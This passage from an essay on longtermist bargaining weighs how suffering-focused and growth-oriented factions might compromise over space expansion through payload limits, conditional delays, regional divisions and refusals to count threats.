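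| Limit on what probes carry | Whatever it hoped to do with the banned cargo | Inspection before launch and an enforcer on board | Less suffering everywhere, if the limit covers the right things |
| Division of regions | The galaxies it hands over | Respect for borders millions of light years away | Control over its own region and no say elsewhere |

Dividing regions loses far more value than the other options for someone who values every galaxy equally. Handing over 1 per cent of the galaxies loses as much as waiting 50 million years, and if the other side keeps them empty, it prevents only 1 per cent of the suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a split in which one group gets the Milky Way and another gets the other galaxies. This works well when neither group much minds what the other does, but suffering reducers do mind, because a tortured animal matters to them wherever it lives.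 A division between countries would also conflict with the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids them to claim territory in space. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* discusses "interstellar parks", whole planetary systems that everybody agrees to leave as wilderness, which might be easier to reconcile with the treaty.

As an alternative to dividing the universe, Tomasik proposes that all factions agree on a compromise payload and spread it evenly. Every probe would carry the same mixture, so no faction could benefit by grabbing more than its share. The agreement could include a ban on microbes. Total utilitarians would lose little from the ban, since a planet of wild animals is a poor way to produce happiness, but a biocentrist who wants to fill the galaxy with life might have to give up nearly everything.

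Checking that a probe's software will never create a suffering mind is much harder than inspecting the probe for spores before it leaves. In the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal with a supplement on governing space, a commenter quotes the supplement's concession that even a superintelligent AI might need to reflect for some time before it could say exactly what to prohibit as torture.

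The parties could combine these terms. In the worked example, the growth-oriented side would lose about 0.01 points from a fixed delay of a thousand years. If people spent that time working out a payload limit and building enforcers, and the growth-oriented side lost another 0.1 points from the limit, it would still do better than with no deal. The suffering-focused side would have to judge the limit and the enforcers good enough before launch, but it could still object then.

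### The power to say "not yet"

A conditional delay can give one side a veto. In the worked example, the suffering-focused side has a 1 per cent chance of blocking expansion before it signs an agreement. If the agreement forbids launch until that side is satisfied, that side can then block expansion whenever it likes. It could demand further concessions each time the condition was nearly met, or sincerely keep finding new reasons to worry.

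The growth-oriented side should refuse such terms unless it is very confident that the wait will end. It gains 0.9 points from the ten-thousand-year deal, so a chance of about 0.9 per cent that the test is never passed would cancel that gain. Few people could honestly be that confident about a test that nobody has designed yet.

A final date would solve the problem, but it would also tempt growth-oriented parties to wait it out without doing the research. The standard of proof could instead become easier to meet over time. For the first few centuries, launch might require the consent of both sides. After that, it might need only a majority of a panel that both sides helped choose, and eventually it could go ahead unless the panel found a specific danger. The suffering-focused side would lose its veto gradually, and would have a strong reason to say early what would satisfy it.

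### When one side is weak

People with strongly suffering-focused values may have very little bargaining power. If their chance of blocking expansion is one in a million, the growth-oriented side should wait at most 5,000 years to eliminate that chance, and only if waiting carries no risk. With a removable risk of one in ten million a year, the longest acceptable wait falls to about ten years.

Weak parties are easy to satisfy, since someone with a one-in-a-million chance of victory should prefer almost any real safeguard to continued opposition. Even a ten-year delay might be useful if AI speeds up research as much as some people hope. Suffering reducers can also offer things unrelated to expansion, as Victoria offered Paul money for poverty relief in Ord's example. Some growth-oriented people are unsure of their values, so they may want safeguards even if they get nothing in return.

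Another complaint, which is harder to answer, is that a bargain based on power ignores those with the most at stake. The beings who might suffer in space don't exist yet, so they will have only as much influence on the bargain as the people who choose to speak for them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that many oppressed groups won better treatment by organising and protesting, which chickens can't do. Digital minds might be even worse off, because their makers could design them never to complain.

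### Threats

The prospect of a bargain gives people a reason to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there.

Suffering-focused parties are especially easy to threaten in this way. Suppose a growth-oriented faction announces that, without a deal, it will run its settlements twice as cruelly. Expected suffering at the disagreement point rises from 99 points to 198, and the suffering-focused side would do better to accept immediate expansion without safeguards. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if people carried out such threats with even a small share of future resources, the future could lose most of its value according to views that weigh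 suffering heavily. Decent people might lose out even if nobody carried out a threat, because they would be less willing to make threats.

The parties could agree to ignore threats when they set the disagreement point, counting only what each side would have done if it had never expected to negotiate. Ordinary campaigning against expansion would count, because suffering reducers would do it anyway, but a threat of extra cruelty would not. In practice it is hard to prove what someone would have done, and it is unclear whether any legal system could both prevent threats reliably and remain acceptable to everyone. Suffering reducers have reason to settle before anyone can simulate minds in large numbers, while no one could yet carry out a threat to make such minds suffer.

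### People who won't trade

Some people regard their values as sacred and are insulted when offered money to give them up. According to Tomasik, such offers seem to make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to an exchange in which the other side also gives up something sacred.

A delay might pass that test. A person who sees spreading life as humanity's duty would only have to postpone it, not renounce it, for the sake of beings who might otherwise suffer. The promise is harder for the suffering-focused side. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can justify a single tortured mind would have to let an expansion begin that will almost certainly contain tortured minds. She might never endorse it, but she could agree to stop obstructing it if she thought the alternative was an earlier expansion with more torture.

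Other parties might refuse because they would rather gamble. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks a happy brain's value rises with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the value of all of it, so it would prefer a 50 per cent chance of everything. He thinks such agents are rare. One of them would refuse any division of the galaxies but might still accept a delay, which would barely change its chance of getting everything.
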